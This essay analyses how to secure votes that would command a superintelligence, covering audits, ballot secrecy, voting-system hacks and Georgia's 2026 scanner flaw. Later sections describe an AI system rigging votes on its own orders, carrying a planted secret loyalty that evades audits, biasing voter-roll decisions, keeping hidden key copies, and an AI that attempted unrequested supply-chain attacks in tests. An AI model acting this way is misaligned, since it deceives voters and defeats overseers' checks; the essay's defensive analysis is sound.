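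The constant γ allows the audit to continue after an error. If the machine recorded a blank ballot as a vote for the command, the auditors need to check 68 more ballots. If it recorded a vote against the command as a vote for it, they need to check 341 more. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), auditors assume the worst about any ballot they cannot find. An opponent who destroyed about 29,300 ballots for the command, or one in 341 of all ballots, could therefore probably force a full hand count, although the command would still win it.

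Without records of individual ballots, the auditors can use a ballot-polling audit, which resembles an opinion poll of the paper ballots. In a simple version, they start at 1, multiply by 1.02 for each sampled ballot in favour and by 0.98 for each one against, and stop when the result passes 1/α, which is 20 at a 5% risk limit. On average this takes about 2 × ln(1/α) / m² ballots, where m is the margin, according to *DiffSum* (2015).

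| Risk limit | Comparison audit, no errors | Polling audit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 312 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 479 | 23,000 |
| One in a million | 1,436 | 69,000 |
| One in a billion | 2,154 | 104,000 |

Cutting the risk of missing a wrong result from one in 20 to one in a million takes less than five times as many ballots. The 1,436 ballots would come from about 1,360 of the 13,000 polling stations, so a few thousand people could finish the audit in a day. The sample would be no larger if 6 billion people voted with the same 2% margin. A risk of one in 20 would be reckless for weekly votes, because an attacker who falsified every count could expect to succeed within about 20 weeks. At one in a million, the attacker's chance of succeeding even once in ten years of weekly votes is at most about 0.05%.

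Halving the margin doubles the sample needed for a comparison audit and quadruples the sample needed for a polling audit. An attacker who switches only 100,001 votes leaves an official margin of two votes, which forces a full hand count. To make the true winner appear to lose by 2%, he has to switch 200,000 records, and a sample of 1,436 ballots then has about a one in four trillion chance of missing them all.

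These figures are for a yes-or-no question. At the 2025 research seminar that Benaloh and colleagues recorded, Blom, Ek and Teague described challenges still holding back audits of ranked-choice elections. Officials could avoid these challenges by asking about one command at a time. A worldwide vote might also need a separate sample from each country, and Stark notes that the simplest polling method cannot handle this.

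### Machine records and ballot secrecy

Comparison audits need far fewer ballots, but the records they use can reveal how people voted. Georgia's scanners store a record of each ballot in random order, and a software flaw lets people restore the original order. Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, gave a public AI assistant records from Georgia's May primary and the 2022 report on the flaw. With voter lists, scanner logs and check-in records, he could match most ballots to specific voters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in U.S. elections*. Georgia officials say they will scramble the records before releasing them.

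Poll workers could instead tip the ballots onto a table and mix them before scanning. The scanner could then print a number on each one, so that auditors can find it later without learning when it went into the box.

Polling audits don't use these records. Verified Voting's *Differences Between RLA Methods* (2020) rates polling audits as easier for the public to verify, but they cannot show which ballots a machine misread. If officials can mix the ballots reliably, a comparison audit is the better choice for a vote on commands to a superintelligence, because it gives much more certainty for the same work.

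### Printed ballots that voters did not read

Some polling stations, including Georgia's, have touchscreens that print the ballot. A hacked touchscreen can show "for" and print "against". The scanner then reads the paper correctly, so the auditors find a perfect match even though the result is wrong.

Rivest still counts such systems as software independent because he assumes enough voters will notice errors. Experiments suggest few do. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard, J. Alex Halderman and co-authors ran a mock election with 241 participants on machines that changed one choice on every printout. Without special prompting, 40% looked over their ballots and only 6.6% told a poll worker about an error. Signs made little difference, but spoken reminders after printing helped. Philip Kortum, Michael Byrne and Julie Whitmore ran another mock election in which most participants did not examine the printout,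 but about three quarters of those who did noticed the changes.

A ballot with one question would be easier to check than the long ballots in these experiments. If 6.6% of voters still complained, an attacker who misprinted 100,001 ballots would cause about 6,600 complaints. Officials would then face the same disputes as with infected phones.

Having voters mark paper ballots by hand avoids the problem. People who cannot do this unaided, such as blind voters, still need machines, but officials can limit the damage by reserving the machines for them. If 1% of voters used machines, about 51,000 of them would support the command, and changing all of those ballots would not reverse the result.

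### False paper

Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has tampered with the ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". The audit could even do harm if the machines counted correctly and an attacker then swapped enough ballots, because it would lead to a hand count of the false ballots, and that count would replace the true result.

Ballots can be easy to swap once they are in one place. At five grams each, 100,001 ballots weigh half a tonne and fit in a van. If officials store 500,000 ballots in each of 20 warehouses, the staff of one warehouse could let the van in at night. Instead, people from both sides can count the ballots at each polling station before the boxes move, sign the total and post it on the door. Anyone can then compare a later count with thousands of signed totals.

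Even with perfect custody, auditors will count a ballot cast in an abstainer's name or under an employer's threat as valid, because the paper is real. Rivest notes that if an electronic poll book leaves no paper record of each person who voted, officials have to trust software for the number of voters. Signatures on a paper list solve that problem, though observers must still check that they belong to real voters.

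### The seizure in Fulton County

Governments can take ballots by legal means. On 28 January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant took more than 600 boxes of records from Fulton County, Georgia, including its ballots from the 2020 presidential election. Officials had counted the state's votes three times, once by hand, and Joe Biden had narrowly won each time, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department can keep 2020 election ballots seized from Georgia's Fulton County* (2026). Donald Trump, who had lost that election and was president again by the time of the search, still claimed without evidence that fraud had cost him Georgia.

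FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge rules Justice Department can keep seized Fulton County ballots* (2026) traces the investigation to a referral from Kurt Olsen, whom the president had appointed to oversee election integrity. Agents were looking into claims that some postal ballots were suspicious because they had no folds. The county's experts offered innocent explanations, such as that military ballots are printed differently.

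In May, Judge J.P. Boulee let the Justice Department keep the ballots. CBS News' *Judge denies Fulton County's request to return 2020 ballots seized by FBI* reports that he found the FBI's affidavit "defective in some respects", with misleading statements about the count. But he ruled that the county had copies and had not shown that the government callously disregarded its rights. He added that his view might change if the government held the records for a long time without bringing charges. Scripps News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* reports that prosecutors had charged nobody after ten months.

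Prosecutors also demanded the names and contact details of the county's 2020 election workers. A judge blocked the demand in July, and Law360's *Feds Turn To 11th Circ. In Battle For Ga. Election Workers' Info* reports that the government planned to appeal. Such demands may discourage people from counting votes.

In November another judge ordered the county to give its digital copy to Georgia's Republican-controlled State Election Board, as Groves (2026) reports in *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*. The county appealed, citing ballot secrecy, and the judge suspended her order. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, reports in *Fulton County Had Until 5 p.m. to Turn Over Election Records* (2026) that the county and the court clerk would not vouch for the copy's accuracy or completeness because the FBI had made it.

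Even if the FBI has altered nothing, the county can no longer show that from its own custody records. This did not endanger the 2020 result, because officials had finished counting years earlier. In a vote on a command to a superintelligence, a government that opposed the command could seize the ballots before the audit. Officials can reduce this risk by finishing the audit within a day or two and giving both sides images of all the mixed ballots on election night. An image does not prove that the paper ballot was genuine, but if both sides hold identical sets, a government cannot quietly produce different ballots later.

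### Counting every ballot by hand

Rival parties that count every ballot by hand do not need a sample or a machine. Appel and Stark caution in *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020) that hand counts are also open to mistakes and deliberate manipulation. In a 2012 experiment by Stephen Goggin, Michael Byrne and Juan Gilbert, hand counters had error rates of up to 2%, and reading each ballot aloud while others marked a tally was more accurate than sorting ballots into piles. Stephen Ansolabehere, Barry Burden and co-authors compared original counts with recounts in Wisconsin's 2011 and 2016 elections and found that scanners had been more accurate on average than people counting by hand.

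A hand count with a 2% error rate can still be useful when the margin is 2%, as long as the errors don't favor one side. In a vote of 5.1 million to 4.9 million for a command, misreading 200,000 ballots would typically shift the margin by about 900 votes if each mistake were equally likely to help either side. But if all the mistakes hurt the command, counters would misread 102,000 of its ballots and it would lose, 4,998,000 to 5,002,000. People from both sides therefore need to see every ballot.

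A team of four that reads 600 ballots an hour could count the 769 ballots at an average polling station in about 80 minutes. Counting the whole vote would take 52,000 people. That is feasible once a year, but weekly votes would take about 3.5 million hours of counting a year. Officials who hold frequent votes would probably have to rely on scanners and audits.

### Bribing or deceiving thousands of people

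According to Stark's slides, altering or replacing a large amount of paper generally takes many accomplices. An attacker who wants a superintelligence could afford them. If he needed one accomplice from each side at 2,000 polling stations, paying all 4,000 people $100 million each would cost $400 billion, less than a third of the placeholder budget. If each had a 0.1% chance of giving the plan away, the chance of it staying secret would be about 2%. At 0.01% each, it would be 67%. He would also risk being reported by people who refused. If three in four refused and 1% of those 12,000 people reported the offer, officials would receive 120 reports.

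Officials can make a briber's task much harder by drawing lots on the morning of the vote to decide which counters work at which station. Suppose each station has two counters from each side, and he needs all four to swap ballots there. If he has bribed 5% of all counters, he can expect to control, on average, less than a tenth of one station. If he has bribed half of them, 26,000 people, he can expect to control about 812 stations and has to swap 123 ballots at each.

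Deceiving officials may be easier, because someone who doesn't know about a plot cannot confess to it. An AI system could phone thousands of station heads in their supervisors' voices and tell each one to hand the ballot box to a new driver, giving a different excuse each time. The best protection is a short set of rules that no message can override, such as a rule that no box leaves the room until people from both sides have counted and signed. The caller would then have to persuade rival counters to break a rule together.

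None of this works where one government controls the counters on both sides. In a worldwide vote, some countries would have no independent party to send observers, and their signed totals would be whatever the government wanted. Foreign observers could help if the government let them watch every station from when the empty box is opened until the total is signed.

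## Testing voting systems: what attackers have found

Audits can catch a false count only after people have voted, and they cannot restore the secrecy of a ballot that someone has read. Officials therefore also need to find faults in their software before an election.

### How outsiders test a voting system

- *Open code.* The developer publishes the program so that anyone can check it. Cryptographers can find errors in the mathematics this way, whereas a server with a faulty proof looks normal to someone attacking it from outside.
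- *Public intrusion test.* Officials put a copy of the system online, invite people to break in, and usually pay for the faults they report. If the staff get no warning of particular attacks, officials also learn whether the staff notice them.
- *Independent review.* Experts with no stake in the system examine its design, and sometimes how people run it day to day.

A review can find problems that don't involve software. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (Appel and Stark, 2024) examined a plan for American soldiers to vote at kiosks on military bases. The kiosk would send each vote over the internet and print a paper ballot for the soldier to mail home. Officials would count the electronic votes and use the paper ballots in a risk-limiting audit. Appel and Stark pointed out that only about 5% of American voters live in states where such audits are binding. In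 the other states, the plan would be ordinary internet voting, however well the kiosks worked.

A clean test shows only that the testers found nothing in the time they had. If a system has ten serious faults and the testers have an independent 80% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. They will probably miss at least one, and an attacker needs only one.

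An election that runs smoothly doesn't show that the voting system is secure. *Pakistan's Internet Voting Experiment* (2019) describes a 2018 trial for citizens abroad, in which 7,419 people registered to vote online. The trial was uneventful, but the election commission reported that the system violated ballot secrecy, enabled coercion and left nothing to audit.

### Websites that outsiders could take over

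In 2010 Washington, D.C., planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website, and first held a mock election that anyone could attack. Within 48 hours, a University of Michigan team led by Halderman used a small mistake in how the program handled uploaded files to gain almost complete control of the server (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012, *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*). The team replaced every vote and worked out how nearly everyone had voted. The server also held login letters for voters in the real election, which an intruder could have used to vote in their place.

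Officials noticed nothing for nearly two business days, although the team had made the final page play the university's fight song. The system's intrusion detector could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack. The District then dropped online ballot return, though voters abroad could still download a blank ballot to print and mail.

Washington, D.C. opened its internet voting test with three days' notice. In *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack* (2010), Halderman said that, as far as he knew, only his team had worked seriously on security throughout the test. If they had been busy that week, the test might have ended without a break-in, and the District would have collected real votes on a server that outsiders could control.

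In the first week of voting in the March 2015 New South Wales state election, Halderman and Vanessa Teague discovered that the iVote website loaded extra code from an outside server with weak encryption. An attacker on the network could have used this flaw to change votes in voters' browsers. Officials had not noticed it and fixed it after a warning. By then people had cast about 66,000 votes on the vulnerable site, and the last seat in the upper house was later decided by about 3,200 votes.

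The election commission and Scytl, the Spanish company that supplied iVote, compared the risk to "that of a postal worker manipulating a postal vote". *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) replies that they misunderstood the difference in scale. A parliamentary committee asked for an independent inquiry before the 2019 election. New South Wales used iVote again that year, but in 2021 it failed during council elections and a court voided three of the results. The state did not offer iVote at its 2023 election.

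### Votes that malware or insiders could change

In *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues asked whether the system could withstand attacks by dishonest insiders and hostile states. They observed officials at the October 2013 municipal elections, read the published code, and built a copy of the system to attack. In the laboratory, malware on a voter's computer could steal the vote, and malware on the counting server could change the total. They also found lax security in daily operations, according to AFP's *IT experts urge E-stonia to drop Internet voting* (2014). Because they did not attack the live system, the study cannot show whether officials would have noticed an attack.

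Estonia kept internet voting and in 2017 introduced a version in which the counting server has to prove that it decrypted the ballots correctly, which lets auditors catch a corrupt server. The main defence against malware on a voter's computer is still the checking app, which few voters use.

In 2018, West Virginia let some overseas voters use a phone app from the American company Voatz, which stored the votes on a blockchain. Voatz did not publish its code, and Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the app apart without the company's help. In February 2020 they reported that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone or the company's server could change or block her vote, and that someone who only watched her network traffic might learn how she voted. The blockchain gave no protection, because an attacker could change the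 vote before it arrived there.

Voatz rejected the study, partly because the researchers had used an old version of the app. A month later Trail of Bits, a security firm hired to examine the system for Voatz and Tusk's organisation, confirmed the findings and added many more. Nobody running the earlier pilots had reported these faults. West Virginia chose a different system for its 2020 primary.

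### Encryption and proofs that did not work

In the summer of 2019, Moscow published part of the code for its city council election and invited people to break the encryption. The system encrypted each ballot three times with ElGamal, but this only tripled the work of breaking it, and its numbers had fewer than 80 digits. Pierrick Gaudry, one of the developers of Belenios, showed that an ordinary computer could calculate the private keys in about 20 minutes. The city switched to longer numbers, and Alexander Golovnev then found that the new version still leaked some information about each vote. Moscow corrected that too before the election in September. Gaudry and Golovnev published their results together in 2020. The public test worked as intended, since outsiders found two faults that officials had missed.

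The Swiss case in the same year was worse, because the fault was in the proof that protects the count. Swiss Post had bought a system from Scytl in which servers shuffle the encrypted ballots and prove that they have not changed any. To make this proof, a server must commit to certain numbers, much as Anna committed to a vote under everlasting privacy. In her case, anyone who knew the link between the two public numbers could open her entry either way. The Swiss system let a server generate such public numbers itself, without showing that it did not know the link between them. A corrupt server could therefore have replaced votes and produced a proof that passed every check.

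Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague published this finding in March 2019, about five weeks after Swiss Post released the code. Two other cryptographers, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, found it independently. Swiss Post said that a 2017 review had identified the error, but that Scytl had not corrected it. New South Wales, which was about to hold an election with Scytl software, confirmed that its iVote system had the same fault.

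Swiss Post was running a public intrusion test at the time. About 3,200 people took part, and nobody manipulated a vote or broke into the electronic ballot box. That result alone would have suggested the system was secure, but the researchers then found two more errors, one of which affected the version that cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew the system, took over the code and rebuilt it, and trials resumed in 2023.

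French citizens abroad cast about half a million online ballots in the legislative election of June 2022. The state had published no full description of the system, so Alexandre Debant and Lucca Hirschi reconstructed it from the law and from the program that ran in voters' browsers. They found that an attacker who controlled the voting server, or in some cases only the connection to it, could read votes or alter the result despite the receipts given to voters. Officials had not detected the faults before the vote. They acknowledged the faults when Debant and Hirschi reported them privately, and began adopting the proposed corrections for later elections.

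No public evidence shows that anyone has used these faults to change a real result. But the Michigan team erased most traces of its attack from the server's logs, so a careful attacker might leave no evidence. Keeping the code secret did not stop the researchers who studied Voatz and the French system, and it would be even less likely to stop a state.

### Swiss Post's test in July 2026

Swiss Post now repeats its intrusion test every year. According to inside-it.ch's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026), attackers from 5,479 internet addresses in 107 countries tried to break into a copy of the system in July, about twice as many as in 2025. They sent in 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs in rewards. None got into the electronic ballot box.

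One of the six faults was of high severity. Swiss Post says it could only have made the voting server unavailable, without endangering votes already cast. In a vote on a command to a superintelligence, that might be enough to defeat the command, because an attacker could shut down the server in the last hours, when he expected the command's supporters to vote.

The test is good evidence that an ordinary hacker cannot easily break in from outside. It does not cover the printing works that produce the voters' code cards or the canton staff who look after the keys, and a lost key had stopped Basel-Stadt from counting its online votes four months earlier. The rewards are also sized for much lower stakes. An attacker with the placeholder budget could offer a tester $100 million, less than a ten-thousandth of that budget, to report a fault to him instead.

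### Georgia's ballots and a $20 coding agent

Springer's study of Georgia's May 2026 primary shows how AI can help a non-specialist exploit a known fault. The scanners number the ballot records in an order that looks random but that anyone with the right method can reverse. Researchers published this flaw in October 2022. Springer, who writes in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that he is not a security researcher, paid $20 for access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs until it reaches a goal, and gave it the 2022 paper. Within a few hours, without refusing or raising a concern, the agent had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9% of those cast in person in 114 counties.

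The order alone does not identify anyone, but by combining it with the public lists of early voters, Springer could identify the ballots of about 1% of them with certainty, because only one ballot fitted. With further public records for one small county and one busy voting centre, he could match most of about 2,500 early voters to a specific ballot, and nearly all the rest to one of two ballots. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (2026) reports that more than 2,200 people were identified "with fair certainty".

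The flaw gives vote buyers and coercers evidence of how people voted, which a polling booth should deny them, but it does not let anyone change a vote. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office said that matching voters to ballots involved a fair amount of guessing. He also said that postal votes would be easier to buy or coerce (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times). That is probably true, but people who vote by post know that others may see their ballots, whereas these voters went to a polling station and believed that nobody could see theirs.

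The manufacturer had a certified fix in March 2023. Georgia did not install it, and the state's software had not changed since it bought the machines in 2019. Officials estimated that technicians would cost $15 million, about $3.60 for each ballot cast in November 2026, and the legislature did not provide the money.

After Springer's study, the state treated the published records as the problem.

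- In July the secretary of state's office told counties to remove the data that he had used, and it later began working with a vendor to scramble the records before publication.
- In August the State Election Board rejected a rule that would have forced the update. Some members doubted that they had the authority, and others thought it was too late.
- Shortly before early voting, the board voted 3–2 to urge the update anyway. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia election board urges voting software update over privacy* reports that the manufacturer had offered the software free, but that the secretary's office said it was at least $30 million short.
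- In the same week the board considered a Republican proposal to shuffle the paper ballots by hand before scanning. One member worried that ballots would fall out and go uncounted. The board adjourned without a vote, according to CBS News' *Georgia voting flaw raises ballot secrecy concerns weeks before midterm elections*.

Georgia therefore voted on 3 November with the flaw still in its scanners, and relied on withholding and scrambling records. Nobody has publicly shown whether that protected the November ballots, but it came too late for ballots from the May primary. *I learned my ballot wasn't secret. Georgia must protect voters' rights* (Glover, 2026) recounts how, three days before the election, a stranger using only files from the state's website correctly told one voter, with his consent, every choice he had made in the primary.

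### The November 2026 midterms

NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) found no widespread disruption on election day. The reported attacks targeted public information. A surge of traffic temporarily took down Washington State's online map of ballot boxes, according to KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026) adds that analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by that evening.

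The US government had cut staff and money for election security at CISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026). CISA released its plan for protecting the midterms 40 days before the vote, which state officials complained was too late.

One of the two most instructive failures, both accidents, happened in Westchester County, New York, where the scanners stopped accepting ballots. KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues* (2026) traces this to a program update that officials had made after preparing and testing the equipment. Voters left their ballots for staff to scan later, and some commentators took the delay as a sign of fraud.

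In Seminole County, Georgia, staff forgot to upload a memory card. State officials noticed because polling places had checked in about 388 more voters than the county had reported ballots. FOX 5 Atlanta's *How a 388-vote discrepancy changed who won a Georgia House seat* reports that the Democratic candidate had led by 58 votes until the missing ballots put the Republican ahead. Testing the software would not have caught this mistake, but comparing the two totals did. The same comparison could expose an attacker who deleted votes without also changing the check-in lists.

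A later audit of Georgia's 4.2 million ballots confirmed every outcome. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports discrepancies in 204 ballot images, about one in 20,600. But scanners make those images, so hacked scanners could falsify both the images and the count. An audit of a vote on commands to a superintelligence should use the paper ballots. Georgia will replace its whole voting system before 2028.

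### Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same tools. XBOW, a security company, used AI to find a flaw in a web application of the US Election Assistance Commission, the agency that advises states on running elections. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* that the flaw could in theory have given an intruder almost full access to a server. The server had no connection to voting machines or voter rolls, but an intruder might have used it to get further into the agency's network. The commission fixed the flaw well before the midterms.

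AI hacking tools are also improving quickly. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, estimated that the length of hacking task these systems could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest systems were ahead of that trend. The institute also tested AI systems on simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that other organisations rely on. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

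If each run were independent, ten runs would give Astra a 97% chance of at least one success and the earlier system 48%. These rates come from a simulation, and real networks may be harder to attack. The instructions did not ask for the attack, so the rates reflect how often each system tried it as well as how often it could succeed. Election offices should still take these results seriously, since many buy their software from the same few suppliers.

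AI speeds up finding a flaw, writing an attack and writing a correction, but it does much less to speed up installation, which requires money, certification and technicians who visit each machine. In Georgia, 49 months passed between the publication of the flaw and the midterms. The correction took about five of those months and was available but not installed for the other 44. If AI had produced a certified correction on the first day, the machines would have been exposed for only about 10% less time. Springer writes that AI cut an attacker's work of turning a research paper into a working program from weeks or months to hours.

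The Election Assistance Commission could act quickly because it had to repair only one application. Georgia has tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners. AI therefore helps defenders where one office can correct the software in a day, and attackers where a correction has to reach thousands of machines. Publishing a flaw used to be fairly safe even if officials were slow to fix it, because few people could exploit it. Springer argues that researchers now have to reconsider how they disclose flaws.

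Installing the correction in a hurry creates a different danger. In October, the election security expert Ben Adida warned Georgia's board that an update just before a major election could cause bigger problems, and Westchester's scanners soon became an example. Officials usually avoid this by freezing the software for some time before polling day. With weekly votes on commands to a superintelligence, even a one-month freeze before each vote would be permanent. Officials would have to either install barely tested software between votes or keep using software with known flaws. At Georgia's pace, about 190 weekly votes would have taken place between the release of the correction and the midterms.

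Officials can reduce this problem by using less software and keeping fewer records. Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance, which campaigns for transparent elections, argued in the same Associated Press report that the only acceptable answer in Georgia was to stop recording information that can link a ballot to a voter. A scanner that does not store the order of the ballots cannot leak it, however old its software is. If poll workers also mix hand-marked ballots before scanning them and auditors read the paper, an unpatched scanner can delay the result but is very unlikely to change it. Phones and voting websites have no paper ballots to fall back on, so their owners would have to keep fixing flaws faster than attackers could find new ones.

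## When the superintelligence runs the election that commands it

Attackers can find faults in voting software faster than officials fix them, and counting ballots by hand every week would take millions of hours a year. A superintelligence could find the faults and count the ballots, probably better than anyone else. Officials who already have one will be tempted to let it run the whole election, from the voter roll to the result, which would decide the system's own next orders.

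### An order, a hidden loyalty or an aim of its own

The system may rig a vote because the people who currently command it tell it to. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn that leaders who want to seize power could use AI systems that obey only them to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Elections are also run by people who might refuse to rig them. Swapping paper ballots at 2,000 polling stations takes about 4,000 accomplices, but if an obedient system looks after the ballots, one person can give the order and nobody else has to know.

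Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties. A system's makers could train it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and it could pass the loyalty on to later systems it helps build. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in small language models. Audits that only questioned the finished models mostly missed it, but screening the training data exposed the planted examples. Inspectors need all the training data for this, and makers who had planted a loyalty would leave those examples out. The loyalty also appeared only in certain conversations, and an election system could be just as selective. A system that cheated only in votes on lifting its limits might pass every rehearsal and hundreds of weekly votes before it cheated.

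The system may also have aims its builders did not intend. Training is imprecise, and a system can do well in every test while pursuing slightly different aims. It might, for example, favour commands that increase its computing power.

A complete public log of instructions would expose a commander who ordered a fraud, but not a hidden loyalty, because the makers train that into the system and never have to mention it again. If the system commits fraud for its own aims, investigators will find no order and no planted training examples, and perhaps no person who profited.

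A commander who cheats also makes it easier for a system with its own aims to cheat him. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. Suppose a president orders the system to rig the vote against one command and sends the human counters home so that nobody notices. He then cannot tell whether the system also changed the results of that day's other votes.

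Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. A commander could try to get round this by dividing election fraud into ordinary requests. He could ask the system to clean the voter roll in one region, close some polling stations there for repairs, and remind everyone in the other regions to vote. The system would have to judge what these requests achieve together, and everyone else would have to trust its judgement.

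### Whom the system obeys while people are voting

The system may be running hospitals and power stations, so it cannot stop taking orders whenever people vote. The obvious rule is to keep each command in force until a new one replaces it.

This rule can cause trouble even when nobody means harm. Suppose voters ordered the system to eradicate malaria and are now voting on whether to cancel the project. A system that pursues its order single-mindedly has a reason to switch 100,001 votes, because a cancelled project will fail, and it would not be disobeying anyone by switching them. The rules therefore have to state that no command is ever a reason to influence a vote, including a vote to cancel that command.

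The government or company that gives the system its everyday instructions may also want a particular result. One safeguard is to forbid anyone, at any time, from instructing the system to do anything to the roll, the ballots, the voting equipment or the people who run the election. This is better than forbidding all new instructions between the opening of the polls and certification, because with weekly votes that ban would almost always be in force.

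Emergencies need an exception. If the voting server fails in the last hours and only the system can repair it in time, somebody must be able to authorise the repair. A panel of five with members from both sides could do this if four agreed and the panel published the instruction at once. Two members who expected to gain from the failure could block the repair, but if people can vote on paper instead, a refusal would only cause a delay.

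### Which work outsiders can check

For each job in an election, officials can ask whether outsiders could check the work without trusting whoever did it. If outsiders can, it matters much less that a superintelligence did the work.

| Job | How outsiders can check it | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or shuffling encrypted ballots | Published proofs | Whether anyone kept a record of whose ballot was whose |
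| Counting paper ballots | People from both sides count again | False ballots in the box |
| Keeping the roll | A public log of changes, and visits to a sample of voters | Bias in borderline decisions |
| Settling complaints about changed votes | No reliable way | Which complaints are true |
| Certifying that phones are clean | Surprise tests catch some infections | Malware that detects the test |
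| Keeping votes secret | No way | Copies of keys or ballots |

Even a sound check covers only part of the election. For example, a valid proof that the ballots were counted correctly does not show that they came from real voters.

Keeping the roll requires judgement. Suppose 520,000 records are borderline, because an address is out of date or two entries may belong to one person. Half of these people support the command and half oppose it, and fair officials would admit about half of each group. A system that can guess people's opinions from what they have written admits 90% of the opponents and 10% of the supporters instead. The command loses 104,000 votes and its opponents gain 104,000, so the ten-million example ends with 4,996,000 votes for the command and 5,004,000 against. The system has still admitted half of the borderline voters, and it can give a plausible reason for each decision.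 Clerks who repeated a sample of the decisions would often disagree with the system, but on such records they would also disagree with each other. They would need to know how people voted to be sure that the system had favoured the command's opponents.

Officials can avoid this by removing the need for judgement. Before the vote, they could write a mechanical rule that anyone can rerun on the same records. Or they could let everyone with a borderline record prove their identity at a polling station. Similarly, nobody has to judge complaints about changed votes if everyone who complains can vote again on paper.

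Certifying that phones are free of malware has no such substitute. An inspector who finds malware can show it to others, but finding none proves little, especially if the superintelligence wrote the scanner.

Secrecy is even harder to guarantee than a correct count, which the system can prove, because nobody can prove that they have kept no copy of the data. If the system held enough of the trustees' keys, it could read every ballot without leaving a trace and give its next commander a list of the people who had voted against him. People should therefore hold the keys on computers that the system cannot reach.

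Officials could keep AI out of the election, use it for work that people check, have several AI systems check one another, or rely on the superintelligence to protect the election.

### Keeping AI out

Without AI, people from rival parties count paper ballots by hand at each polling station. If something goes wrong, somebody has a fair chance of noticing, because two counters may disagree, the number of ballots may not match the list of voters, or an accomplice may confess. Voters can also understand the whole process, which will matter to the losers. However, the count needs about 52,000 people, which is probably too many for weekly votes.

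The attackers would still use AI. A strong system could imitate supervisors' voices, find out which counters have debts, and search thousands of pages of procedures for a gap. Officials cannot keep AI out of everything around the election, such as the counters' phones and the news.

### An untrusted worker and a small checker

In the next arrangement, the system does the heavy computation and officials assume that it may be lying. This is possible because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people need a while to find the two numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do, no matter who found them or why.

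A count could work as follows.

1. Before the vote, officials publish exactly what kind of proof they will accept.
2. The system shuffles or adds the 10 million encrypted ballots and writes the proof.
3. A short program that people wrote, the checker, reads the ballots and the proof and prints "accept" or "reject".
4. Both sides, newspapers and universities run checkers of their own. Anyone whose checker rejects the proof has to name the step that failed, so that others can test that step.

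The checker can be short because it does little. If it has 2,000 lines and a careful reader covers 100 lines an hour, one person can read it in 20 hours, so hundreds of people could each read all of it. At the same rate, a complete voting system of 500,000 lines would take one reader 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

If the system miscounts and cannot forge a proof, the checkers reject its result within hours. But a fraud that exploits the design of the proof may leave no sign. An error in the design that Swiss Post bought would have let a corrupt server write false proofs that passed every check. Researchers found the error by reading the published code. A superintelligence might find such an error before people do, or solve the hard mathematical problem the proof depends on. Correctly working checkers would then accept a false result.

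The proof also does not stop the system from recording its shuffle, so at least one other server in the chain has to belong to people who hide their records from the system.

### The compiler beneath the checker

People write the checker in a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine instructions that the computer runs. The compiler can add instructions that aren't in the checker's source code, as Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The same attack could be used against an election checker.

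1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code, the text that programmers read, so that whenever it compiles the checker, it adds an instruction to accept one particular false proof.
2. He adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes again.
3. He compiles the altered source code and installs the result.
4. He restores the original source code. From then on, anyone who reads the source code of the checker or the compiler finds nothing wrong, but every new compiler still contains both changes.

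Thompson's own version planted a back door in the program that checks passwords. Wheeler (2010) recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used it successfully against another group at his employer, Bell Labs, and that nobody there ever detected it. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting a claim that it contains no hidden code, but this does not help if a superintelligence wrote the software.

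Wheeler's test for this attack uses a second compiler from a different maker.

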